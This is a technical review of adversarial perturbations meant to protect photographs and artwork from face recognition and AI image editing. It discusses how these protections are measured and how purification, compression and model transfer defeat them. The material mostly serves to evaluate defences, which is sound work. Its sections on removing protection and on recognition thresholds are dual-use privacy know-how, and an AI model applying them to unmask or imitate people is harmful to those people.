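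The two kinds of success count also treat a lost identity differently. If an editor is asked to turn a man into a zombie, and the protection leads it to produce a convincing zombie with another man's face, Abdel Magid and colleagues would record a failed edit. Gu and colleagues ask their judges only about the instruction and the quality of the picture, so they would probably count the same output as a successful edit and a failed protection. Lee and colleagues are closer to Abdel Magid and colleagues, since they think it is usually enough if the original content doesn't survive the edit. A person who fears a convincing fake of herself cares whether the face is still hers, but someone worried about a false picture of a public event may care more about whether the scene looks real than about who appears in it.

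## Judging protection against face recognition

Face recognition software can estimate whether an edited picture still shows the sitter's face. Many photo owners also want protection from this software, because companies such as Clearview AI collect photographs from the web and use them to identify strangers. The software does both tasks by comparing two lists of numbers.

### From a photograph to a match

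A recogniser finds the face in a picture, then crops and straightens it. A neural network turns the crop into a vector, often of 512 numbers, and photographs of the same person get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual comparison is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ · ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two face vectors is 1 when they point the same way and usually close to 0 when they come from unrelated people. Some recognisers scale the vectors to length 1 and use the L2 distance between them, which gives the same ranking because ‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2cos(a, b).

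Many of these networks were trained with ArcFace, a method from 2018. It gives each person in the training set a direction and measures the angle θ between that direction and the vector of each photograph of that person. ArcFace scores the right person by cos(θ + m), where an ordinary classifier would use cos θ. The margin m is typically 0.5 radians, or about 29°. A photograph 40° away from the right direction is treated as if it were 69° away, so its score drops from 0.77 to 0.36, and training keeps pulling it closer to that direction. Each person's photographs end up in a tight cluster, well apart from everyone else's. "ArcFace similarity" usually means the cosine similarity from one of these networks. The networks differ in architecture and training photographs, so a similarity of 0.45 can mean different things from one network to another.

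The operator of a recogniser sets a threshold, the lowest similarity that counts as a match. A common method is to compare many pairs of different people and set the threshold so that only a tolerated share of the pairs, called the false-match rate, count as matches. With a million pairs and a false-match rate of 1 in 10,000, the threshold is the similarity that only 100 pairs reach.

Suppose a face recogniser gives two photographs of a woman a similarity of 0.80, and adding a protective perturbation, often called a cloak, to one of them lowers it to 0.45. The photographs still match if the recogniser's threshold is 0.40, so the cloak fails, but it succeeds if the threshold is 0.50. The drop in similarity is the same in both cases, so reporting only the drop doesn't show that the cloak works. An operator who tolerates more false matches can use a lower threshold, which makes the cloak less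 likely to work.

### Verification and search

*LowKey* (Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes verification from identification. Verification, which is used to unlock phones, checks whether two photographs show the same person. Identification compares a new photograph, the probe, with a gallery of photographs of known people and looks for the closest matches.

In a gallery search, the right person can come first even at a low similarity. If a new photograph of the woman has a similarity of 0.45 to her cloaked pictures and at most 0.38 to anyone else's, she is the top result. A system with a threshold of 0.50 would return no name, but a police officer who looks through the 50 closest candidates would see her first. A single uncloaked picture of her in the gallery, with a similarity of 0.80, would be enough to identify her even if all the others were cloaked.

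### Fawkes and LowKey

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, set out to corrupt the photographs from which a recogniser learns a face. The owner cloaks her pictures before posting them, and each cloak moves a picture's vector towards that of a very different person. The recogniser then links her name to the wrong vectors, so an uncloaked picture from a security camera should look more like somebody else. The optimiser solves

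minimise ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x_T)‖ over δ, subject to DSSIM(x, x + δ) < 0.007

where Φ is the network that produces the vectors and x_T is a photograph of the other person. DSSIM is a distance based on SSIM, usually (1 − SSIM) / 2, so the budget corresponds to an SSIM of about 0.986. As in Glaze, a penalty enforces the budget.

Shan and colleagues report at least 95% protection in their main laboratory tests and 100% against three commercial services, Microsoft Azure Face, Amazon Rekognition and Face++. The 100% result is for cloaks optimised on an adversarially trained network. Ordinary cloaks protected every test photograph on Azure, 34% on Rekognition and none on Face++. All these commercial results come from 82 photographs of one co-author. In a separate laboratory test, protection fell below 39% once more than 15% of a person's training pictures were uncloaked.

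LowKey is designed for gallery search. It moves a picture's vector as far as possible from the original's and subtracts a penalty for visible change:

maximise (1/2n) · Σᵢ (‖fᵢ(A(x)) − fᵢ(A(x′))‖² + ‖fᵢ(A(x)) − fᵢ(A(G(x′)))‖²) − α · LPIPS(x, x′) over x′

Here x′ is the protected picture, f₁ to fₙ are four recognition networks, A crops and aligns the face, and G blurs the picture. Using several networks makes the perturbation more likely to work on an unknown one, and the blurred term favours smooth changes that survive light filtering. The formula sets no fixed limit on LPIPS.

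Cherepanova and colleagues protected the gallery pictures of 100 of the 530 celebrities in FaceScrub, a standard face dataset. The gallery for Amazon's service also held a million pictures of other people. The table shows how often each service found the right person from a new photograph.

| Service | No protection | Fawkes | LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, first result | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
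| Amazon, top 50 | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft, first result | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

On Amazon, Fawkes pushed about one person in six out of first place, but nearly all of them stayed in the top 50, so the protection would barely hinder an investigator who checks the whole list. The much larger gallery and the different photographs are probably among the reasons this result falls short of the 100% reported for Fawkes. Shan and colleagues had also warned that they did not design Fawkes for services that match faces by similarity, as Amazon's does.

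LowKey's test results against commercial face recognition services date from January 2021, and a company can replace its recogniser at any time, so they aren't evidence that LowKey works against the services of 2026. More recent comparisons of protective perturbations, such as those by Ye and colleagues (2025) and Abdel Magid and colleagues (2026), evaluate generated or edited pictures and don't test whether a recogniser can identify the owner in a new photograph.

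### Why published photographs lose their protection

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) argues that no tool of this kind can protect people for long. People have to choose a perturbation before posting a picture, and they can't change it in copies that others have already made. Whoever trains the recogniser can keep those copies and try every method that appears later.

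The test used FaceScrub with one protected person at a time, and the results are averages over 20 people. The recogniser's collection included 70% of the protected person's pictures, all perturbed, and the other 30% served as new, unprotected photographs. The recogniser gave each new photograph the name attached to the most similar picture in its collection. The error rate is the share of new photographs that got the wrong name.

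The tools worked well against WebFace, an older recognition network, whose error rate was between 55% and 77% for protected people and 8% for everyone else. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues then ran the public tools on pictures of 265 other people and trained WebFace to name both the original and the perturbed versions correctly. This cut the error rate for protected people to no more than the average for unprotected people. The researchers did not need to know how the tools worked.

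Waiting for a better recogniser also defeated the protection. The first version of Fawkes, from July 2020, substantially raised the error rate only on WebFace, the network it was optimised against. Version 1.0, from April 2021, caused a 100% error rate on the newer network it was optimised against and also worked on several older networks, but it failed on MagFace, which had come out a month earlier. LowKey worked against MagFace but not against a version of CLIP that the researchers had adapted to faces. That network misidentified only 16% of the photographs of people protected by LowKey, about twice its usual error rate.

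Updating the tool doesn't protect pictures already posted. Fawkes 1.0 had fooled one network completely, but when half of a person's pictures carried the older cloak and half the new one, that network's error rate was only 6%, because the recogniser could match new photographs to the pictures with the older cloak. Even a perfect tool would do little for people who already have uncloaked pictures online, since a company could limit itself to pictures posted before the first cloaking tools appeared.

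An experiment with ordinary image classifiers gives weaker support. The researchers made adversarial examples against four networks available in 2015 and tested these examples on later networks. The perturbations reduced accuracy from 76% to 8% on a network from December 2015, and from 83% to 57% on one from October 2020. The researchers overstate the result when they call the attack "near-ineffective" on later models, since a loss of 26 points is still substantial.

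The tests used curated photographs and only one protected person at a time, which may have made recognition easier. But the faces were already aligned and all the same size, which favours the tools because the perturbations didn't have to survive a recogniser's unknown preprocessing. Counting only the first result also favours them, since an investigator may look at a longer list. Tests of two tools can't establish the prediction that every future perturbation will eventually fail. Still, lasting protection requires a perturbation to work against every later recogniser, and a single one that resists it is enough to identify the owner. This argument is weaker for short-term protection, since a cloak may still help if the tracker never updates its recogniser or the owner needs to stay unidentified for only a few months.

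### What the tool developers say

The Fawkes developers had conceded part of this in 2020. Shan and colleagues wrote that a later workaround could expose pictures already protected. They did not think Fawkes was future-proof, but they expected cloaks to improve along with recognisers. Ben Zhao, one of the developers, told the University of Chicago's computer science department that he expected short-term countermeasures but thought such tools would keep "a significant role" in the long run.

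These statements predate the critique and don't address its main point, that users can't add a better cloak to a picture someone has already copied. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people need laws restricting face recognition. In an article reproduced by UChicago CS, Emily Wenger, another Fawkes developer, agrees that regulation might help but expects companies to exploit loopholes. She says tools like Fawkes "fill that gap". Her argument is reasonable for people who would post their pictures anyway, but Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that false confidence in a tool can leave people worse off if they would otherwise have kept their pictures private.

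### How visible the attacks are

Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal (2021), in *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, tested four attacks on face verification. They took 500 pairs of photographs, each pair showing the same person, and altered one photograph in each pair until the recogniser no longer matched it with the other. The attacks could only query the recogniser, in most cases up to 10,000 times. The match threshold was an L2 distance of 1.14, equivalent to a cosine similarity of 0.35 for unit-length vectors.

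Online workers saw an unaltered face and a heavily altered one as examples, then judged, one at a time, whether ten faces had been altered. Eleven people judged each face, and the majority answer counted. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded at budgets of 12 and 20, and how often the majority was right, compared with about 50% for guessing.

| Attack | Success, 12 | People right, 12 | Success, 20 | People right, 20 |
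|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 85.2% | 47% | 99.8% | 60% |
| Bandits | 89.2% | 42% | 99.8% | 54% |
| Square | 85.8% | 71% | 99.8% | 97% |
| SimBA | 40.6% | 56% | 97.8% | 59% |

Square was by far the most visible at the higher budget, partly because it always used all of it, while the others stopped as soon as they succeeded. People noticed changes more easily on brightly lit faces with a lot of visible skin.

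Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues conclude that no attack reached 100% success without people detecting it. Bandits came very close, since its 54% detection rate is hard to distinguish from guessing with about 100 images per figure. But attacks that stop early leave a picture just past the threshold, so a slightly more lenient recogniser might match it again. The workers also couldn't compare the pictures with the originals, whereas an owner could.

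The study also found that neither L2 nor DSSIM tracked visibility well. Bandits at its highest budget and Square at its lowest both had an average DSSIM of 0.033, but people judged 54% of the Bandits images correctly, compared with 71% of the Square images. Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues also note that the two measures rise together so closely that reporting both adds little.

A DSSIM budget set on small pictures also doesn't carry over to large ones. All the attacks in that study had an average DSSIM of at least 0.010, and several were close to undetectable. Fawkes has a stricter budget of 0.007, which Shan and colleagues tested on pictures of 224 by 224 pixels and described as barely detectable. *Oriole* (2021) applied the same budget to 54 photographs of at least three million pixels each and found obvious changes, such as wrinkles, shadows and irregular purple spots on one boy's face.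 SSIM's tolerance of broad blotches may explain part of this.

### Identity scores on generated portraits

Researchers also use recognisers to judge whether a protected portrait still lets a generator copy the sitter's face. For a single edit, they can take the ArcFace similarity between the faces in the original and edited pictures. A picture from a fine-tuned generator has no single original, so identity score matching (ISM) compares each generated face with the average vector of the person's clean photographs:

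ISM = average of cos(f(generated face), average of f(clean photographs))

Researchers usually report ISM with the face-detection failure rate, the share of generated pictures in which a face detector finds no face. Low ISM and a high failure rate are supposed to mean strong protection. The comparison by Ye and colleagues includes neither measure, although half of it concerns portraits.

A protection can seem to work because the face detector fails, even when people still recognise the sitter. Suppose a generator makes 100 portraits covered in streaks, and people recognise the sitter in 90 of them. The detector finds a face in only 40, with an average similarity of 0.60. If the tester gives the other 60 pictures a similarity of 0, identity score matching (ISM) is 0.24 and the protection looks strong. If the tester leaves them out, ISM is 0.60. Neither number measures whether people can recognise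 the sitter, which they can in at least 50 of the 60 pictures without a detected face. Testers should therefore report the detection failure rate separately from the similarity of the detected faces, and show people a sample of the pictures in which the detector found no face.

The choice of network can mislead in the same way. Cherepanova and colleagues optimised one version of LowKey on a single ArcFace network, which found the right person in its top 50 for only 0.1% of new photographs. A second ArcFace network, with a different architecture but the same training photographs, still did so for 49.6%. If a tester scores a protection with the network used to create it, a low similarity may show only that the perturbation fooled that network. Badly aligned faces or the wrong colour order can also lower every similarity. A tester can check for these simpler mistakes by scoring a few more clean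 photographs of the sitter with the same code, since they should score high.

Even without such mistakes, protection can lower the identity score a lot while barely changing how often edits succeed. Abdel Magid and colleagues protected full-body photographs with PhotoGuard and edited them with FIBO Edit. Average ArcFace similarity was 0.46, compared with 0.84 for edits of unprotected photographs, but the share of successful edits was almost the same (81.3% and 81.8%). The model that judged the edits was supposed to reject any that changed the person's identity. Either it missed many changed faces, or the ArcFace score fell because of damage that would not stop a human viewer from recognising the person. The faces were small, about 112 by 112 pixels in one example, so minor artefacts could have changed the ArcFace vectors a lot. Asking people to pick the photographed person out of several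 similar-looking people would show which explanation is right.

A low identity score isn't always the right goal. If a protection makes the editor return the portrait unchanged, the edit has failed completely, but the ArcFace similarity between the output and the original is close to 1.

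## Testing protection after processing and on other models

Most effect scores for protection against editing and imitation come from tests that pass the protected file directly to the model used to make the perturbation. Published photographs rarely reach that model unaltered. A website may compress and resize them, and someone who wants to edit one may purify it first or use an editor the owner never tried.

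The owner chooses δ to disrupt f_s(x + δ, c), where f_s is the surrogate and c is the prompt. The adversary gets f_t(P(x + δ), c), where P is everything that happens to the file before editing and f_t is the model the adversary picks. The optimisation included neither P nor f_t. For example, if a perturbation raises one pixel by 8 steps, lowers its neighbour by 8, and repeats this across the picture, halving the picture's width averages each pair of neighbours and cancels the perturbation. Broad blotches would remain after resizing, but they are usually easier to see.

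Developers of protection tools knew that processing an image might weaken its protection. In the original Glaze study, Shan and colleagues added noise to protected artworks, compressed them, and tried to repair the results by denoising and upscaling. They reported that protection still succeeded more than 85% of the time. Later critics doubted that these tests were as strong as a real imitator's attempts would be.

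### Comparing imitations from protected and unprotected art

The best-known challenge is *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024). The researchers tested Glaze 1.1.1, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, a tool designed to stop people from fine-tuning a generator on someone's photographs. They used work by five historical artists and five contemporary ones whose work was probably uncommon in the generator's training data. For each artist, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected images and generated pictures for ten prompts. They did this once with the protected images unprocessed and once with each of four methods for weakening the protection, most of which used only tools anyone could download.

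Online workers then compared two pictures made from the same prompt, one by a model fine-tuned on an artist's protected art and the other by a model fine-tuned on the same artist's unprotected art. Five people judged each pair. In one study, workers chose the picture that looked better, and in another, the picture that better captured the artist's style.

success rate = votes for the imitation from protected art / all votes

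A rate of 50% means protection made no difference, and a rate near 0% means it almost always made the imitation worse. This design has a baseline that most ISR tests lack, because when an imitation would have failed anyway, the unprotected version in the pair fails too.

The most effective processing method had a median success rate above 40% for each of the three tools. It worked about as well on contemporary artists (43.5%) as on historical ones (42.2%). Hönig and colleagues call the best imitations indistinguishable, on average, from those made from unprotected art. This slightly overstates the result for this method, since people still preferred the imitations made from unprotected art in about 57% of votes, but the result is much closer to no protection than to full protection.

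They also report that imitators beat the unprotected baseline by trying all four methods and keeping the best result for each prompt. An imitator can do this, but the reported result exaggerates the methods' quality because the same votes determined both which result was best and how it scored. If everyone had voted at random, the highest of four results with five votes each would average about 72%.

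The most worrying result for artists may be that people preferred the imitation from Glaze-protected art in 30% of cases even without any processing to defeat the tool. The original Glaze study's results imply at most 10%. Its raters judged that 6% of imitations from protected art succeeded and 4% of those from unprotected art failed, and the imitation from protected art could win only if it succeeded or the other one failed. Hönig and colleagues attribute the difference to their fine-tuning script, a standard one that used a different software library, model and settings from the Glaze team's. The raters also differed, since the Glaze study used artists, so the script may not explain the whole gap.

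Most of the artists Hönig and colleagues approached didn't want to take part in a study that might expose weaknesses in these tools. The researchers argue that lay judgements still matter because lay people buy art. This is a fair point about lost sales, but an artist might notice a failed imitation of brushwork that a customer would miss.

Protection also varied greatly between artists. The processing worked worst for artists whose style the generator imitated badly even from unprotected art, so some apparent successes of protection may reflect the generator's limits. Artists have no way to check whether their own style is one the generator imitates badly.

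### The Glaze team's replies

The Glaze team had already answered one purification paper, IMPRESS, in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023). After running the IMPRESS code, they objected that its evaluation relied on automated scores and that the method did poorly on artists who weren't already well known to the generator. The 2024 study addresses the first objection with human votes and the second with nearly equal results for the two groups of artists.

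In their reply to Hönig and colleagues, the developers of Glaze confirmed that the attack had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0. They argued that it also destroys part of what the imitator wants to copy, because it replaces pixels of the artwork with a model's estimates. They said that faces, textured art and high-contrast art suffer most, while smooth, flat-coloured styles are more vulnerable to imitation. The attack may indeed work less well on the kinds of art that suffer most, but the raters in the 2024 study do not seem to have minded the loss much, since their votes on quality and on style gave very similar results. The Glaze team first tested its own version of the attack and, after receiving the researchers' code, acknowledged that the researchers' version produced better pictures.

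Hönig and colleagues found that Glaze 2.0 and an updated Mist were no better at resisting their methods. The Glaze team then released version 2.1, which it describes as stronger against this attack, and showed the improvement with sample pictures rather than success counts. A few months later, *GLEAN* (2024) reported promising results for a purification model trained on images from version 2.1. The main change listed for version 2.2 in Glaze's *Protecting Artists from Generative AI* is support for newer graphics cards.

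Glaze's developers describe it as "not a permanent solution" and link to two known attacks, IMPRESS and one from 2024. But they also assure artists that cropping, compressing or adding noise to a picture does not break the protection. Hönig and colleagues found that noise alone significantly weakened Glaze 1.1.1. Artists who read only the assurance could easily overestimate how well Glaze protects their work.

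### Detecting a perturbation and removing it

Software can recognise patterns left by perturbations that people cannot see. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) produced examples with the public protection tools and trained a model to recognise what the tools add. They report a true-positive rate of 99.98% and a true-negative rate of 100% for Nightshade, which poisons training data. At these rates, the model would miss two of 10,000 Nightshade images and raise no false alarms on 10,000 ordinary ones.

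These figures measure detection only. The LightShed project's website gives 99.98% as the "accuracy" of detection and adds that the method "effectively removed" the protection, so a hurried reader could take the number as a measure of both. A detector could be almost perfect even if the restored pictures were blurred or still partly poisoned, so restoration needs a separate test of how close the cleaned picture is to the original and whether a model trained on it behaves normally.

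Detecting a protection matters even if nobody removes it. A company that finds protected pictures in its training data can leave them out. This prevents Nightshade from corrupting the model but gives artists who only wanted to be left out what they wanted. An imitator can use detection to decide which pictures to clean. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) finds that perturbations from Glaze and Nightshade are visually subtle but consistently detectable, so a low closeness score does not show that a protection is hidden from software.

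LightShed learns from examples of particular protection tools. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (2026) argues that recent advances in generative AI threaten protective perturbations more generally, and that the threat may grow as image-to-image models improve. A model's developer can also weaken protection without altering the pictures. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) describes an image encoder that reacts less to small perturbations, and reports that this encoder neutralises both Nightshade and protections against editing.

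### From the surrogate to another model

Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, tested protection in stages, each moving the adversary's set-up further from the owner's. They made perturbations on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with six tools, within an L-infinity budget of 16/255, and ran 2,100 editing tasks. They edited the protected images first with the same model, then with Stable Diffusion 2.0, and finally with each model after purifying the images. They trained their strongest purifier without any protected images, and its generator has a different architecture from the surrogate model's.

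The table gives the LPIPS distance between the edited protected image and the edited original. The bottom row shows how purification affects an image that was never protected.

| Protection | Version 1.5 | Version 2.0 | Version 1.5, purified | Version 2.0, purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 0.488 | 0.507 | 0.310 | 0.301 |
| AdvPaint | 0.581 | 0.561 | 0.270 | 0.269 |
| DiffusionGuard | 0.557 | 0.506 | 0.271 | 0.260 |
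| Mist | 0.555 | 0.552 | 0.343 | 0.343 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.554 | 0.553 | 0.365 | 0.368 |
| SDS | 0.523 | 0.494 | 0.278 | 0.272 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.258 | 0.253 |

Changing the model version made little difference. LPIPS fell by more than 0.03 for only one of the six tools, and disruption measured by PSNR was slightly stronger on version 2.0 for four of them. The perturbations evidently transferred well between these two related models, at least by output distance, although Zhao and colleagues interpret the small changes as a sign of an inherent weakness across models.

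Purification cut AdvPaint's distance on version 1.5 from 0.581 to 0.270, almost the same as for an unprotected image that went through the purifier. Most of the remaining distance therefore comes from the purifier's own changes to the picture. The distances for PhotoGuard and Mist stayed somewhat above that of the purified unprotected image, so some of their perturbation, or the damage it did to the picture, probably survived.

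Before purification, the protected images had average LPIPS distances of 0.258 to 0.462 from their originals, a strength that Zhao and colleagues describe as the upper limit of realistic use. When the perturbation budget was halved to 8/255, purification brought the output distances for all six tools to between 0.255 and 0.267, almost the same as the unprotected baseline. At this lower budget, ordinary JPEG compression reduced DiffusionGuard's output distance from 0.449 to 0.240, but AdvDM's only from 0.384 to 0.347. A website that compresses uploads could therefore unintentionally weaken one tool's protection badly while hardly affecting another's.

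As in the earlier tests of editing, output distances can't show whether an edit followed its instruction. In another stage of the study, Zhao and colleagues adapted PhotoGuard, AdvDM and Mist to Step1X-Edit, an editor with a newer architecture, and tested them on that same editor. Edits of the protected images had LPIPS distances of 0.336 to 0.422 from edits of the clean images, but their CLIP scores were slightly higher (20.6 to 21.3, against 20.4). CLIP may have missed the requested details, but these scores provide no evidence that protection stopped the editor from following the prompt. Purification with a different model of the same general architecture reduced the LPIPS distances to between 0.175 and 0.199.

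The fine-tuning tests are easier to interpret. When models were fine-tuned with DreamBooth on unprotected images, a classifier recognised the intended category of object in 59% of the pictures they generated. This fell to 24% with images protected by PhotoGuard and rose to 61% once those images had been purified. In tests of imitating three artists' styles, CLIP assigned the right genre to 99.7% of pictures when the training art was unprotected and 0.7% when it was protected by Mist. Compressing the protected art raised the score to 90.3%, and purifying it raised the score to 99.3%. Both measures are coarse, since a picture of the wrong dog still counts as a dog, but they suggest that ordinary processing can remove protection that almost completely disrupts training.

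Zhao and colleagues also tried protected images on ChatGPT-4o, Gemini Pro and several other editors that people use. They report that all of them edited the images about as well as clean ones. They give example pictures rather than a count, so the evidence shows that such edits can succeed but not how often. Even so, people could defeat a protection without meaning to, just by using their normal editor.

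The study's title refers to what happens afterwards. When an adversarial example fails to transfer to another classifier, that classifier simply gives the right answer, but an image generator that a protection fails to disrupt can produce a clean copy of the picture. The adversary can then use this copy in any editor, including the one the protection would have disrupted.

#### Counting failed edits after transfer

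Dong and colleagues measured transfer between models by ISR, the share of edits that fail. When they made their perturbations on Stable Diffusion 3 and edited the images with the same model, their method's ISR was 79%. When they made the perturbations on InstructPix2Pix instead, the ISR on Stable Diffusion 3 was 49%.

If 19% of the edits would have failed without protection, as in the tests by Abdel Magid and colleagues, the perturbation stopped about 74% of the otherwise successful edits in the first case and 37% in the second. These figures are rough because the baseline comes from other editors and a stricter judge, but they suggest that switching the surrogate halved the protection. The effect is much larger than the one Zhao and colleagues saw between two versions of Stable Diffusion, perhaps because InstructPix2Pix and Stable Diffusion 3 have less in common. A claim that a protection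 "transfers" should therefore name both the surrogate and the editing model.

### Perturbations designed to survive

Qiu and colleagues try to explain why existing protections fade. The encoder of a typical diffusion model computes a mean and a spread for each number in its compressed description of the picture, then draws the number at random from that distribution. Most protections try to change the means. Across five encoders, they estimate that a change to the image alters the means by at most about 0.8 times the size of the change, but the spreads by up to 6.5 times.

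The diffusion process then adds noise:

z_t = √ᾱ_t · (z₀ + δ_z) + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · noise

Here z₀ is the encoded picture, δ_z is what remains of the perturbation, and ᾱ_t shrinks as the noise increases. Qiu and colleagues say this shrinking weakens the perturbation. But the formula shrinks the picture by the same factor, so shrinking alone can't explain why the generator restores the picture without the perturbation. They argue more convincingly that the generator has learned to restore plausible pictures from noise, and that the sitter's face is more plausible than the pattern on top of it.

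Their tool, VOID, targets the spread of the encoder's random draws instead of their mean. It makes the draws so erratic that the picture's structure breaks down, and it counteracts the prompt's influence on the result. Qiu and colleagues compared VOID with 24 other defences under ten imitation methods. They report an average FID of 365, against 113 for the strongest alternative. They also claim that VOID withstands purification and imitators who know how it works.

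The last claim matters most, because an imitator who knows how a tool works can target its weak point. So far, the only evidence for it is the developers' own tests. Glaze and Mist were also said to resist processing, but modest changes to the attacks proved those claims wrong. VOID's high FID supports the claim that it disrupts generation more than its rivals do, but a test with attacks chosen by outsiders would be much better evidence that its protection lasts.

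### Building protection into the model

Another response is to change the model. *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, an October 2026 workshop paper by Kang, Park and Ahn, builds on GuardDoor. That 2025 proposal retrains a diffusion model's autoencoder, the encoder and decoder that compress and restore images, so that it turns images with a known protective perturbation into a high-contrast pattern but handles other images normally. The perturbation can then be much fainter, because it only has to trigger a response the model already has. Kang and colleagues used Mist with a budget of 2/255.

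Anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it to ignore the trigger. Kang and colleagues tried to prevent this by simulating such retraining while they trained the autoencoder. In the table, protection is the LPIPS distance between edits of protected images and edits of clean ones. This distance was 0.225 with the original autoencoder. Fidelity is the PSNR between the new and original autoencoders' versions of unprotected images.

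| Training | Protection before attack | Protection after attack | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No simulated attacks | 0.751 | 0.118 | 30.9 dB |
| Short simulated attacks | 0.764 | 0.107 | 29.8 dB |
| Long simulated attacks | 0.743 | 0.622 | 25.7 dB |

The first two versions lost their protection after one pass through the attacker's training images, while the third kept most of it after 20 passes. The third version's PSNR of 25.7 dB corresponds to a typical change of 13 steps per pixel value, which affects every user of the model, including those who never asked for protection. The benefit also varied between runs, ending at 0.622 in the first and 0.495 in the second. Late in the attack, the edits degraded into texture instead of showing the intended pattern, and LPIPS can't distinguish this texture from working protection.

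The proposal works only if attackers can't obtain an unmodified autoencoder, because swapping it in would undo the protection without any training. So it can't work for models already public in their original form, including Stable Diffusion 2.1, the model used in the test. The experiment covers only one tool and one kind of attack, and it doesn't test image purification. Even if these problems were solved, an imitator could use a model from a provider that doesn't take part.

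### Whether partial protection is worth having

The developers of Glaze compare it to antivirus software, firewalls and spam filters, which are useful although imperfect. They argue that artists are losing work to imitation now, so a tool that someone later breaks can still prevent harm in the meantime. They attribute to Hönig and colleagues the view that imperfect protection is worse than none. Hönig and colleagues make the narrower argument that artists who trust an insecure tool may publish work they would otherwise have held back, and that the protection also visibly damages their art.

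The comparison with antivirus software fails in one respect, because an imitator can keep using the old files even if artists "re-glaze their images as needed", as the team says they will. The operator of a face recogniser can do the same. Making imitation harder therefore helps most when the harm is immediate, as with a news photograph that someone might fake within hours, and least for a portfolio that stays online for years.

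The argument also depends on how much extra effort a protection demands from imitators, which success rates don't measure. The purifier of Zhao and colleagues takes about a minute per image on one graphics card. Once somebody has built and shared such a tool, other imitators only have to run it. Kang and colleagues call the extra effort their own defence demands from an attacker "a delay on a single consumer GPU, not security". A delay may still deter casual imitators who would give up after one spoiled picture. But they are also likely to use whatever editor or script is popular, and the results for Glaze with a standard script and for commercial editors suggest that this alone can get past a protection.

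False assurance harms only owners who would have acted differently had they known the truth. An illustrator who must show her work to find clients will probably publish it anyway, and for her even a 30% or 40% chance that an imitation comes out worse may justify some visible grain. A parent deciding whether to post pictures of a child can choose not to, so an exaggerated claim could do much more damage. Foerster told the University of Cambridge that "We must let creatives know that they are still at risk", and in the same statement called for better protection tools. Her position seems the most sensible. The case for releasing an imperfect tool is strong as long as its users learn which models and kinds of processing it has failed against, and the assurance that noise and compression don't break Glaze does not meet that condition.

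## Designing an evaluation that is hard to game

Users can learn where a protection fails only if somebody tests it in ways that could make it fail. The seven-step procedure below starts with the purpose and the thresholds, because anyone who sets them after seeing the results can choose ones that the protection happens to meet.

### State the purpose as an outcome

The tester should define the perturbation's purpose as something a person can or cannot do with the image. For a portrait, the purpose might be to prevent a stranger with a public editor from putting the sitter into a new scene and getting a picture her colleagues would believe. Raising the LPIPS between outputs above 0.3 is a poor substitute for this goal, because a low LPIPS is not itself a harm.

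Under this wording, if an edit loses the sitter's identity, for example by putting a different woman into the scene, the protection has worked.

The perturbation's purpose determines which edits to test. In *VETO*, Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026) distinguish closed-frame edits, which change something within the existing scene, from open-frame edits, which move a person or object into a new one. On the editor FIBO-Edit, DeContext at a budget of 8/255 let 10% of closed-frame edits succeed but 32% of open-frame edits. A tester who tried only closed-frame edits would have overestimated the protection. Writing down the purpose takes little effort, but the description can't cover a misuse nobody thought of.

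### Fix the thresholds and the sample

Before running any tests, the tester writes down how close the perturbed image must be to the original, what success rate counts as a pass, which images, prompts and seeds will be used, and the exact question the judges will answer.

Choosing the value of a setting that gave the best result may well have inflated the ISR reported for SIFM, the protection by Dong and colleagues. The setting balances SIFM's two aims, changing the editor's internal features and weakening them. Dong and colleagues tried seven values on Stable Diffusion 3 and got ISRs between 70% and 79%, with an average of 73%. They chose the value that gave 79% and reported that same result in their main comparison. If all seven values were equally good and their results independent, the highest ISR on 100 images would still average about 79%. Results on the same images tend to rise and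 fall together, so luck probably added less than six points.

The remedy is to choose settings on one set of images and report results on another. This leaves fewer images for the final test, and sample size is already a problem. Detecting a true difference between 70% and 79% with 80% probability takes about 360 images per method if each method gets its own images.

Extra edits of the same image help less than extra images. Abdel Magid and colleagues scored 750 edits in each test, but these came from only 50 images. If k is the number of edits per image and ρ is the correlation between verdicts on the same image, the equivalent number of independent edits is

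total edits / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ)

With 15 edits per image and an assumed ρ of 0.3, the 750 edits are worth about 144 independent ones.

A developer can still run the whole test privately, adjust the method and publish only the last run. An outside group that keeps the test images secret can prevent this.

### Measure closeness in a way the optimiser did not

If the optimiser kept the perturbation within an LPIPS limit, the tester should report a different kind of measure, such as SSIM with its per-pixel map or a colour difference, because another version of LPIPS is too similar. Moscow State University (MSU) runs a leaderboard that can help with the choice. It shows how far adversarial attacks shift the scores of many quality measures, but it averages the results over attacks, so a measure that does well on average may still be weak against one of them.

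An evaluation also needs to name the reference for each similarity score. Kang and colleagues measured a PSNR of 25.7 dB between their retrained autoencoder's images and the original autoencoder's. Against the source photographs, the retrained autoencoder scored 24.7 dB and the original scored 27.2 dB. The first figure measures how much the model's output changed, and the difference between the other two measures how much quality its users lose.

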